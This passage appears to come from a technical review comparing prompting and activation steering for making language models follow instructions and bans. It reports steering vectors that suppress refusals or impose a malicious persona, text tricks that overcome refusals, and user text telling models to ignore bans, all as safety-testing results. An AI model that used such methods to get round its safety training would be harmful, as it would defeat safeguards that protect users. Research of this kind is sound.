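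A stronger edit can partly make up for steering fewer tokens. If 128 steered tokens together get 50 times as much attention as one of them, a strength of 0.1 at all 128 should correspond to a strength of about 5 at that one. In a test with 128 tokens, the strength predicted this way gave the closest match between the attention outputs. But matching full steering perfectly might also bring back its drawbacks, so Zhu and Zhu chose strengths based on results instead.

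One edit could produce a whole refusal because a model that has begun with "Sorry" will usually continue refusing. The effect on final answers is harder to explain, because they come after all the working. Later tokens may still attend to the edited one, or the early text may influence what follows. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Whether prompting or steering worked better depended on the task. Prompting did well on positivity, politeness and one of the formatting tasks, while steering gave stronger control on refusals and the other formatting task. The two formatting tasks are the easiest to compare because they are almost identical. In one, the model was told to end with "The answer is" followed by the answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command. In the other, it was told to end with the same sentence but give the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu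 suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, so only the plain-text instruction goes against their usual behavior.

This matters for prohibitions because asking for plain text effectively bans the box. The result fits Rana's finding that a ban fails more often when the model was already likely to produce the forbidden word.

The steering vector for each format came from the difference between prompts with the format instruction and the same prompts without it, so it is the instruction's average effect on the last prompt token. A developer can multiply that effect, whereas someone writing a prompt can only reword or repeat the instruction. Zhu and Zhu tried strengths of up to ten times the average length of an activation.

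However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to prompting. For plain addition, the researchers chose the best of 36 combinations of layer and strength using 50 held-out examples, but they tried only one prompt per task. The prompt for plain answers didn't mention the box, and they didn't test "Do not put the answer in a box", which might have worked better.

### Why no prompt matches a steered activation exactly

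Whether some prompt can copy an edit is a different question, and the answer is almost certainly no if the copy has to be exact. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the same activations as steering. (A mapping is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space, here the space of all possible activations.)

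The proof builds on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so all possible prompts could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Together they reach only countably many points in a continuous space.
2. Take a steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces. The squared distance between them depends on the model's weights through a very smooth kind of function, called real-analytic. A function of this kind is either zero for all possible weights or zero for a set of weights so thin that a random choice has no chance of landing in it.
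3. Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first option.
4. For randomly chosen weights, the probability of a match with that prompt is therefore 0. Adding up countably many zeros still gives 0, so the probability of a match with any prompt is 0 too.

Trained weights aren't random, but Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that training preserves this kind of result. Difference-in-means vectors aren't random either, since they come from the model's own activations, so Mishra and colleagues prove that case separately. They also show that if a vector is designed to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

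### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem doesn't establish how far steered activations are from prompted ones, a question Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. An activation can differ from those produced by every prompt and still be very close to one of them. Fractions are countable, as prompts are, and a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there is always a fraction as close to it as anyone likes. Similarly, steering with a strength of one billionth would be enough to miss every prompt exactly, but the reply would almost certainly be the same as without steering. The theorem also doesn't cover the rounding in real computers, which store each number with limited precision.

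Their experiments give some idea of the distances. They used three small chat models (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B) and ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that gave the model a malicious persona. They then used an algorithm called SipIt to try to reconstruct a prompt from activations. Starting at the first position, SipIt runs every token in the vocabulary, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position.

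SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt on every model, because no token produced an activation close to the steered one. When made to choose the nearest token at each step, it usually returned the original prompt, which produced an unsteered reply.

So these steered activations were clearly some distance from any that SipIt could find. But SipIt searches only prompts of the same length as the original. At the first position there is no earlier text to attend to, so it compared the steered activation with only one candidate per vocabulary token. Longer prompts could produce many more activations at their later positions.

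To allow for this, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. With enough examples, Llama began to behave much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They conclude that the two methods reach a similar result by different means. The distances are weak evidence for this, since 64 examples change the activations in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. Measuring movement along the steering direction alone would have been more informative.

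Different activations can also lead to the same text. When the researchers put a steered reply in the prompt and told Llama to copy it, the model reproduced it word for word, but its activations still differed from those under steering. The prompt contained the answer, so this is not a practical substitute for steering. But it contradicts the claim in one of the paper's captions that steered behaviour "is not exhibited by any real prompt", which the theorem supports only for activations.

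Another comparison, on seven models, measured only behaviour. A simple text-based trick overcame refusals nearly as often as steering in five models and less often in a sixth. It never worked on the seventh, which had been specially trained to resist such attempts, while steering worked 91% of the time. Steering can therefore succeed where a particular prompt fails, although another prompt might have worked. Mishra and colleagues sensibly conclude that someone who can only write prompts may be unable to exploit a weakness that safety testers find by editing activations.

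The theorem is compatible with Heyman and Vandeputte's results. They asked how close steering could get to a particular prompt, and PSR got closer than other wordings of the same request did. Mishra and colleagues used ordinary vectors at a constant strength and measured activations at the edited layer. Heyman and Vandeputte also found a large mismatch at that layer for constant steering, but later layers reduced it.

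### One belief, two ways to change it

A third approach leaves out most of the activations and uses only the probability that the model behaves in a certain way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats this probability as the model's belief in a concept, such as "I am a narcissist". In Bayesian statistics, a belief combines evidence with a prior, which is the belief held before seeing that evidence. In this account, the prompt supplies evidence and steering shifts the prior.

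With N examples of the behaviour in the prompt and a steering strength of m, their formula is:

log-odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

The constant b is the model's starting belief, a measures how much steering shifts it, and γ and α determine how quickly the examples add up. When α is between 0 and 1, each new example counts for less than the one before. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass 0.

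With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering are −6 + √N, so the model needs 36 examples to reach the tipping point. A steering strength of 1 adds 2 to the log-odds and lowers the number of examples needed to 16, while a strength of −1 subtracts 2 and raises it to 64. Near the tipping point, a small change in either the prompt or the steering strength can change the behaviour abruptly.

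Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona, then asked whether it would say certain statements. They fitted the formula's four constants and predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The predicted probabilities correlated with the actual ones at 0.98 on average, and the predicted tipping points correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. They ran the same kind of test on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

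The conditions were favourable because each question had two possible answers, the formula described averages over many questions, and the researchers used only strengths at which behaviour changed steadily. Beyond that range the pattern no longer held, and in some models, such as Phi-4 Mini, steering had no clear effect. The prompts contained examples rather than instructions, so nobody has shown that an instruction such as "do not" can be added to the formula as another term.

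Mishra and colleagues call the account a useful abstraction but object that steering and prompting can't be equivalent, because steering reaches internal states that no prompt can. This is a good objection to the idea that the two work by the same internal mechanism. It is a weaker objection to the formula, which predicts only the odds of an answer, since two different internal states can give the same odds. The formula's good fit also doesn't prove that the model holds anything like a belief, because any two influences that simply add to the same log-odds would produce these curves.

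If the formula does carry over to prohibitions, enough contrary text in the prompt should outweigh negative steering, because a negative strength subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds while the text keeps adding to them. This happened in the persona tests, where after many examples the model nearly always gave the persona's answer at every steering strength tested, including those that pushed against it.

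## Direct comparisons of prompting and steering

Written instructions usually beat steering vectors when researchers tested both on the same ordinary task. Steering did better when the user's text conflicted with the rule the model was supposed to follow, and sometimes when the target was a broad trait such as enthusiasm. Both results depend on how much work went into the prompt and the vector.

### The early lead of prompting

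Wu and colleagues released *AxBench* in January 2025 because earlier tests of steering covered few methods and mostly toy tasks. They used four lists of 500 concepts, two for each Gemma 2 model, and measured how well each method worked a concept into replies to unrelated requests. The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into thousands of features. Another model had labelled each feature with a short description.

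For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Most of the steering and fine-tuning methods used these examples as training data. For prompting, a language model turned the concept's description into an instruction, which the researchers put before the request. Replies were limited to 128 tokens. The table shows the overall score, from 0 to 2, averaged over the two lists for each model.

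| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Input text | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations, with a trained edit in several layers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Weights, with a small trained addition | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, with one trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | Activations, with one vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, with one labelled feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

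Simple steering vectors performed far worse than prompting, but LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model. Wu and colleagues classed LoReFT as fine-tuning and concluded that steering was far behind prompting. However, LoReFT edits activations and leaves the weights alone, so it is also a form of latent-space control. The gap was clearest on the larger model, where prompting improved much more than the other methods did.

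The same benchmark tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. Difference-in-means vectors did this slightly better than a prompted judge model. A linear probe was nearly as good at detection, but its direction scored only 0.10 for steering, another case of a direction that separated examples well but steered poorly.

The low score for sparse autoencoders probably reflects how the researchers chose the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) used a supervised method to select and label features, and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. Wu and colleagues had themselves warned that the automatic labels favoured single tokens over abstract ideas.

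These scores are now largely outdated. Better training has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting, and a 2026 method that imitates prompts scored slightly higher than prompting on the same test.

### Training a vector to add and remove

Much of the *AxBench* team published an improved training method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), in May 2025. Wu, Yu and colleagues argued that earlier methods trained a vector to produce replies with the concept but not to make them more likely than ordinary replies. RePS trains on pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector should make the reply with the concept more likely than the ordinary one, and removing the vector's direction should make the ordinary reply more likely.

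Let L be the average log-probability per token of a reply. The training method calculates two margins:

Δ⁺ = β⁺ · L(with concept) − L(without concept), with the vector added

Δ⁻ = β⁻ · L(without concept) − L(with concept), with the direction removed

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The weight β⁺ is the log-probability of the whole ordinary reply minus that of the other reply, both under the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. It gives extra weight to a reply that the model would almost never write unaided, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The weight β⁻ reverses the subtraction, with the same minimum, and is usually 1.

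Suppose β⁺ is 3. Before training, the reply with the concept has an L of −2 and the ordinary reply has an L of −1, so Δ⁺ is −5 and contributes about 5 to the loss. If training raises the concept reply's L to −0.5 and lowers the ordinary reply's L to −2, Δ⁺ becomes 0.5 and its contribution falls to about 0.47.

RePS is "reference-free", meaning that it does not penalise the steered model for moving away from the original. An earlier two-way method, BiPO, measures its progress relative to the original model, and Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that this limited its performance on unusual behaviours. On one list of concepts for Gemma 2 2B, BiPO's vectors scored 0.199 and RePS's scored 0.756. RePS also varies the steering strength at random during training, which made the results less dependent on the other training settings.

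The next table shows the scores for adding a concept. The 2B and 9B models each have two scores, one for each layer and its list of concepts. "Standard training" only makes replies that contain the concept more probable.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 / 0.731 | 1.075 / 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 / 0.606 | 0.892 / 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
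| Vector, standard training | 0.663 / 0.568 | 0.788 / 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |

The RePS vector beat the prompt in one of six comparisons. On the two Gemma 3 models it reached about 82% of the prompt's score, and its advantage over standard training was small. When Wu, Yu and colleagues repeated some runs with different random seeds, the highest score varied by up to 0.05, so the 0.011 advantage over standard training on the 12B model means little.

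### Forbidding a concept

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested prohibitions by giving the same vectors negative strengths and reversing the concept rating before calculating the overall score. They compared this steering with a prompt, written by GPT-4o mini, instructing the model to avoid anything related to the concept.

The comparison consisted of three tests. The first used concepts from *AxBench*. The second used 20 rules about form, such as writing in capitals, using emojis or answering only in Spanish, and the model had to avoid following each rule. The third used the same 20 rules, but the user's text also told the model to ignore the ban.

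| Test | Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Prompt | 1.397 / 1.396 | 1.447 / 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Concepts | Vector, RePS | 1.205 / 0.929 | 1.100 / 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| 20 rules | Prompt before the request | 0.843 | 0.924 | 0.769 | 0.774 |
| 20 rules | Prompt after the request | 1.034 | 1.220 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| 20 rules | Vector, RePS | 1.039 / 0.983 | 1.124 / 0.960 | 1.104 | 0.960 |
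| 20 rules, contradicted | Prompt before the request | 0.774 | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| 20 rules, contradicted | Vector, RePS | 0.808 / 0.557 | 0.952 / 0.518 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompting outperformed steering on ordinary concepts at every model size. Steering did better on the contradicted rules, and on the 27B model the vector scored more than twice as high as the prompt. These two results led to the claim that prompting is better for enforcing prohibitions in ordinary conditions and steering is better under pressure.

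The claim needs care because the two tests differ in more than the contradiction. In one, a judge model rates concepts such as gambling terms, while in the other, programs check rules of form. The middle rows of the table show that on the 12B and 27B models, the vector already led on the 20 rules without the contradiction, so the change in what is tested and how it is scored accounts for part of the reversal.

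The user's instruction to disregard the ban still lowered the scores of both methods. On the 27B model, the prompt placed before the request lost 64% and the steering vector lost 24%. On the 12B model, the losses were 44% and 21%. On the 2B model, the vector lost more than the prompt, 22% at its better layer compared with 8%. Wu, Yu and colleagues explain the trend by noting that a model that follows instructions better also follows the instruction to disregard the ban.

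They describe steering as more robust on all four models, but on the two smaller ones this depends on the layer, and at the worse layer the vector scored below the prompt. Moving the prompt to after the request had helped in the test without a contradiction, but with a contradiction it lowered the prompt's score to 0.171 on the 12B model and 0.135 on the 27B. With much longer contrary text on the 12B model, the later position did help, and the prompt did about as well as steering.

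The paper is also unclear about what the first test measured. The caption of its results table describes a user trying to override the system prompt, but the text mentions only that a language model rewrote each request to ask for the banned concept. Such a request still conflicts with the system prompt, though more mildly. If a user asks for emojis and the model follows a ban on them, the judge may lower the relevance rating because the response lacks what the user requested.

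Some of the programs that check the 20 rules are stricter than the rules themselves. One rule is to use only passive sentences, so a ban on it should still allow a mix of active and passive sentences. But the program gives the lowest rating to any reply with even one passive verb, so a model that obeys the written ban exactly can score 0. The instruction may also have been poorly worded, since one template for writing it used the phrase "content related to" the rule, which doesn't suit a rule about capital letters.

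Steering against a rule can also produce strange text. In one example, Gemma 3 12B received a request, itself written in capitals, for all-capitals instructions on wrapping a present. The steered model introduced its answer as a guide "using all capital letters" but wrote it with normal capitalization. Vectors worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and particular languages, but poorly against the past tense, the passive and blank lines between paragraphs. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that unusual features provide more signal for learning a vector.

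In both tests with rules, the ban came directly before or after the user's request, so the results don't show how well a ban would hold in a separate developer message on a model trained to prioritize such messages.

### Requests that try to draw out unsafe replies

Wang and colleagues also found that steering coped better with hostile text. Their method, Steering Target Atoms, tries to leave unrelated content out of the vector:

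1. Run the model on safe and unsafe answers to the same questions, and break the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder.
2. For each feature, measure how much stronger it is in the safe answers and how much more often it is active.
3. Keep the features that exceed a threshold on both measures.
4. Convert them back into a single vector, and add it while the model writes.

Their main test, SafeEdit, contains requests designed to get around a model's safety training. These are the results for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

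| Method | Safe replies (%) | Fluency | MMLU (%) | School maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 5.39 | 72.1 | 75.7 |
| Handwritten prompt | 78.7 | 5.41 | 71.1 | 74.8 |
| Machine-written prompt | 75.6 | 5.44 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 91.5 | 5.42 | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| Steering Target Atoms | 95.8 | 5.43 | 70.3 | 71.7 |

The ordinary difference-in-means vector made far more replies safe than either prompt did, while reducing fluency and ability by about the same amount. This is one of the clearest results against the view that steering always harms fluency and ability more than prompting does. The more elaborate vector raised safety by another four points but lowered the mathematics score by four. On a second test, which used text that tends to draw out toxic continuations, the model was already safe 97.4% of the time, so no method could improve it much.

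However, both prompts were weak. The handwritten one was a general reminder to be responsible, which Wang and colleagues tried in three positions, reporting the best result. They produced the other with a template from *AxBench*, which they had worded for multiple-choice questions. The template asks for a prompt that makes a model *include* a concept, even where it doesn't answer the question. A specific instruction about the requests in the test might have done much better.

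They acknowledge that nobody can try every prompt, and offer a second comparison that doesn't depend on finding the best one. They turned each of two prompts into a vector by subtracting the activations for a blank input from the activations for the prompt. Steering with these vectors produced more safe replies than using the prompts themselves, which suggests that the prompts' internal effect was useful but too weak. This result shows only that amplifying these two prompts helps, not that vectors beat better-written prompts.

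Extreme steering strengths also exposed a flaw in the safety score. At strengths above 5, the model gave "safe" replies 100% of the time, but fluency dropped sharply. Strengths below −8 should have made the model less safe, but the score also climbed to 100% because the model was repeating harmless tokens. A model can easily obey a ban by producing gibberish, so adherence results mean little without a measure of text quality. Wang and colleagues recommend strengths between 0 and 6, although they saw fluency fall above 5.

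### Broad traits and exact words

*AxBench* includes both broad and narrow concepts but does not separate them. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the SteerEval benchmark, which tests for the same quality at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the first level is to be enthusiastic, the second is to use celebratory emphasis, and the third is to include the word "hooray". The benchmark has 72 such targets, covering personality, sentiment and features of language.

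The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge model rated the outputs from 0 to 4. The scores below are harmonic means of the concept, relevance and fluency ratings, averaged here over the three models and three subjects.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
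| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Prompting scored near 3 at every level. Steering was competitive with a plain prompt on broad traits, and on Gemma 2 9B both kinds of vector scored slightly higher than the prompt. On exact wording, the difference-in-means vector did barely better than no control. RePS vectors did better, but scored less than half as high as the prompt.

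In Xu and colleagues' table, difference-in-means vectors did as well on the manner of expression as on broad traits, but their performance dropped sharply when the target was a particular string. The paper instead describes control as getting worse with each level of detail. Averaging over many examples of enthusiasm probably gives a usable direction for enthusiasm, but producing "hooray" requires one token to score higher than every other token at some point in the reply.

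This failure doesn't necessarily extend to bans. To keep a word out, a vector only has to lower its probability, which is easier than making the model write the word in a sensible place. Stolfo and colleagues showed in experiments with forbidden words that subtracting a vector can do this. SteerEval's existing questions couldn't have tested such a ban, because the uncontrolled models almost never wrote the required strings.

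For the two broader levels, a few examples in the prompt brought most of the improvement. For exact wording, adding more examples (up to 16) did little and sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because the model copied irrelevant features of the examples. For broad traits, steering scored best at a moderate strength, much as Bas and Novak found.

### Control and quality in summaries

Summaries are a useful test of text quality because readers can compare them with the original text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) used steering and prompting to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries written by 13 models, from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers used difference-in-means vectors at fixed strengths from −5 to 5 for steering, and added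 a short phrase to the request for prompting, such as an instruction to emphasise positive outcomes.

The results for Llama 3.2 1B on news articles show the pattern on small models. Sentiment scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher topic score means more focus on the article's main topic.

| Method | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength −2 | −0.55 | 0.02 |
| Steering, strength −1 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
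| Prompt against | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Prompt in favour | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

Steering and prompting had similar effects on sentiment at a strength of 1 or −1, and steering had a larger effect only at 2 and −2. Prompting improved more with model size, so the two methods were about equal on larger models. Braun and colleagues still describe prompting as the weaker form of control, which fits their small models better than their large ones.

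In the topic column, steering against the main topic cut the score from 0.14 to 0.02, while the prompt barely changed it. This doesn't show that steering enforces a ban on a topic better than a prompt would, because the prompt only asked the model to focus on the article's second topic and never told it to leave the main topic out. In the toxicity test, the summaries contained almost no toxic language to begin with, so neither negative steering nor a prompt could reduce it measurably.

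Prompting had almost no effect on text quality, which supports that part of the common view. Steering had little effect at low strengths but severely reduced quality at high strengths. A judge rated the fluency of 250 summaries per strength, apparently steered for readability. Fluency fell from 0.98 out of 1 without steering to 0.94 at a strength of −1, 0.72 at −1.5 and 0.38 at −2. If topic steering did similar damage, the topic score of 0.02 came with badly degraded text.

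Steering first caused the models to invent facts that suited the vector, such as good news that the article never mentioned. At higher strengths, it made them repeat words associated with the target. A fluency rating would reflect the repetition but not the invented facts, which are arguably worse in a summary. Sentiment vectors led to more invented facts than readability vectors did, and larger models could be steered more strongly before their output got worse.

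Combining prompting and steering gave the strongest control. With Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus steering at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone at strength 1.5. At the same steering strength, the combination could harm the summary more than steering alone, so its advantage comes from needing less steering. Braun and colleagues also tried skipping steering wherever the activation was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened control.

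### What tilts a comparison

The most common flaw in comparisons of prompting and steering is an untuned prompt, which favours steering. Braun and colleagues added one phrase to the prompt for each property, and Wang and colleagues used a prompt template meant for another task. In SteerEval, adding three examples to the prompt raised its average score from 2.96 to 3.23, a gain that a comparison with only the plain prompt would have missed. Even then, the prompt used three pairs of replies, while each steering vector could draw on 70.

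Wu, Yu and colleagues used about 1,000 tuning runs to search over settings such as layer and learning rate for their training methods. They did no comparable search for prompts. The three concepts they used for tuning also came from one of the lists they later reported results on, although three out of 500 can't have changed an average much. Prompting still did better in most of those comparisons, so a better prompt would probably have widened its lead.

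The choice of steering strength can also favour steering. *AxBench* uses separate requests for choosing the strength and for scoring, but both sets come from the same collection, so the chosen strength suits them better than it would suit real users' requests. Treating prompts the same way would mean writing 14 instructions for each concept, to match the 14 strengths tried, and picking the best by the same method. For the contradicted rules, Wu, Yu and colleagues chose strengths using the easier test on the same 20 rules.

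Too little data has the opposite effect, because a poorly chosen strength would understate what steering can do. SteerEval sets aside only five validation samples for each target, and Xu and colleagues don't claim to have found the best settings. Braun and colleagues instead report results for a range of strengths, so readers must decide which one to compare with the prompt.

Judge models can bias a comparison toward either prompting or steering. In *AxBench*, the judge rates replies against the same written description used to make the prompt, while a vector is learned only from examples. If the description is poor, the prompt still matches the judge's criterion, but the vector may not. Judges may also favour long answers, which would reward a method that makes a model ramble. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected this bias when they got higher scores by training vectors without the marker that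 ends a reply.

Another problem with the original *AxBench* data probably favoured prompting. Vectors for mathematics and programming concepts were trained on requests in those subjects but tested on general requests. A prompt needs no training data, so the mismatch couldn't affect it. Wu, Yu and colleagues removed the mismatch for the Gemma 3 models, which is another reason not to compare those scores directly with the Gemma 2 scores.

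Tests with short replies tend to favor steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that prompted models scored higher when they could write more, with the best average at 768 tokens, so they raised the limit from 128 to 768 for Gemma 3. A 128-token limit therefore understates how well prompting works, and it hides some of the damage that builds up when a steering vector acts on every token. Short replies also give a model fewer chances to break a ban, whichever method enforces it.

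*AxBench* and the study of summaries both show that, in ordinary conditions, steering compares better with prompting on small models, because instructions work better on larger ones. Contradicted bans may be an exception, since the prompt's score on the Gemma models fell steadily with size, from 0.774 at 2 billion parameters to 0.275 at 27 billion. It is unknown whether that trend continues in much larger models, and it could reverse in models trained to resist such contradictions.

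## Combining the two, and blocking words at the output

Developers can combine prompting and steering. Stolfo and colleagues, Heyman and Vandeputte, and Braun and colleagues found that adding steering to a written instruction can give more control than either alone, though the text gets somewhat worse. Other methods amplify the written instruction's effect inside the model, so developers don't have to build a steering vector for each rule. With all of these methods, the model can still produce a forbidden word, so guaranteeing that it won't requires blocking the word at the output.

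### Multiplying attention to the instruction

Guardieiro and colleagues propose a method called InstABoost. In every layer and attention head, it multiplies the attention weights on the instruction's tokens by a number M, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1 again. If the instruction had a share a of the attention, its new share is:

a′ = Ma / (Ma + 1 − a)

If an instruction has 10% of the attention, boosting it with M = 5 raises its share to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. Everything else, including the user's question, drops from 90% to 64%. The researchers tried values of M up to 20, and at 20 the same instruction would get 69%.

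On tasks where prompting already beat steering, InstABoost succeeded 93% of the time on average, compared with 90% for prompting alone and 40% for the best steering method. A revised version of the paper, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, groups the tasks by type. The table shows success rates for Llama 3 8B, with the best steering method for each type.

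| Task | Prompt (%) | Best steering method (%) | InstABoost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 52.7 | 88.0 |
| Seeking power or wealth | 86.0 | 58.5 | 92.5 |
| Answering factual questions | 62.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0 | 48.0 | 62.0 |

Of these four types of task, boosting helped most with emotions, and it barely reduced fluency. Its fluency on those tasks averaged 1.74 out of 2, compared with 1.76 for the prompt and 1.20 for a difference-in-means vector. Steering did better on one emotion, joy, where the vector succeeded 90% of the time and InstABoost 66%, but the vector's fluency was only 1.16.

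Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, boost attention only where the instruction gets less than a target share. Their method, SpotLight, multiplies the instruction's attention weights by the target share divided by the current share. With a target of 10%, an instruction at 2% has its weights multiplied by 5, which raises its share to 9.3%.

The two teams disagree about which design is safer. Venkateswaran and Contractor argue that a fixed boost adds too much attention when the instruction already has enough. Guardieiro and colleagues argue that enforcing a target can leave too little attention for the user's question. In their example, SpotLight with a target of 40% made the model express sadness and ignore a question about how to define art. But Venkateswaran and Contractor used a target of 10% throughout. Guardieiro and colleagues also chose each method's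 setting by its success rate, requiring a minimum level of fluency but not of relevance, which could favour targets that are too high.

With SpotLight, the share of IFEval prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points across seven models. But the scores without SpotLight were strangely low. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 47% without it and 54% with it, while other researchers measured 72% for the same model with a plain prompt and stricter scoring. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the task from the instructions, which may have made the instructions harder to follow. The gains may be smaller on prompts that already work well.

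They also tested repeating the rules, which Gamage had recommended without testing. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by about 20% when the instructions appeared only at the start, but by about 5% when the user repeated them at every turn. Repetition requires no access to the model, although SpotLight worked better.

### What boosting does to a ban

Boosting "Do not mention Madrid" multiplies attention to "not" and "Madrid" by the same factor. This could strengthen both the prohibition and the priming, and the method doesn't determine which increases more.

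Boosting also can't correct a misreading of the ban. When the instruction comes first, its tokens can attend only to each other and to a few formatting tokens, so multiplying nearly all of those attention weights by M and rescaling them leaves them almost unchanged. The boost instead makes later positions draw more heavily on the model's existing interpretation of the instruction.

Neither team reports how boosting affects how often a model uses words it was told to avoid. Venkateswaran and Contractor's IFEval scores combine bans with requirements, and Guardieiro and colleagues didn't use IFEval. The closest test in the InstABoost work is the toxicity task, where the instruction asks for a "non-toxic, respectful, and positive" continuation and boosting didn't help.

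SpotLight has somewhat better evidence on banned topics. In one example, the instructions told Qwen 2.5 7B to use the word "blue" and not to discuss investments, and the user asked about investments. Without SpotLight, the model discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum. With SpotLight, it followed both instructions, but it wrote incoherent text when SpotLight's target was set to an extreme value.

In a larger test, seven models received a list of forbidden topics, such as politics and health, and an instruction to reply "I cannot answer" to any question about them. Many questions were worded to hide what they were asking for. SpotLight increased refusals by 6.2% on average, and refusals in exactly those words by 9.7%. Higher targets increased refusals further but also made models refuse more harmless questions, such as how to "kidnap the audience's attention in a speech".

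An earlier method, PASTA, multiplies attention to everything except the instruction by 0.01 in selected heads, which is equivalent to M = 100 in those heads. With PASTA, two of the seven models refused every harmless question. These results suggest that boosting can strengthen a topic ban, but the instruction gave the model a fixed phrase to say, so obeying it meant saying something as well as avoiding the topic.

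### Subtracting one prompt from another

Classifier-free guidance changes the probabilities of the next token and leaves the activations alone. It began in image generation, and *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) adapted it to language models. At each step the model runs twice, once with the instruction c and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

log p̂(w) = log p(w | no instruction) + γ[log p(w | c) − log p(w | no instruction)]

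At γ = 1, this gives the ordinary prompted model. Above 1, it amplifies every change the instruction makes. Yoon and colleagues used the same kind of extrapolation to make training targets for negated questions.

If the instruction is a ban, guidance amplifies its effect even when the ban backfires. Suppose "Madrid" has a probability of 0.10 without the ban and 0.15 with it, because naming the word primed the model to produce it. At γ = 2, guidance raises the word's score to 0.15² / 0.10, or 0.225, before rescaling.

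A negative prompt can avoid part of this problem. It replaces the run without an instruction with a run on a prompt c⁻ that describes what to avoid. *VSF* (2025) writes out this version for image generators, and *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes the equivalent for language models:

log p̂(w) = log p(w | c⁻) + γ[log p(w | c) − log p(w | c⁻)]

To ban "Madrid", a developer could put the ban in c and a request to mention Madrid in c⁻. Both prompts name the city, so much of the priming should cancel, though for guidance this is a prediction based on the formula and not a measured result. Stolfo and colleagues found something similar with steering vectors, where subtracting "include this word" worked better than adding "exclude this word".

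The next table shows an invented example with γ = 2 and a three-token vocabulary. Each token's score is its first probability squared, then divided by its second probability.

| Token | Probability with the ban | Probability with the request | Score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "it" | 0.79 | 0.1999 | 3.12 | 0.75 |
| "zebra" | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

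The banned word drops from 20% to about 1%. But "zebra" rises from 1% to 24%, only because it was even less likely under the request than under the ban. Guidance can damage fluency in this way, so *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* adds a plausibility threshold, which keeps the model from choosing tokens that are very unlikely under the ordinary prompt.

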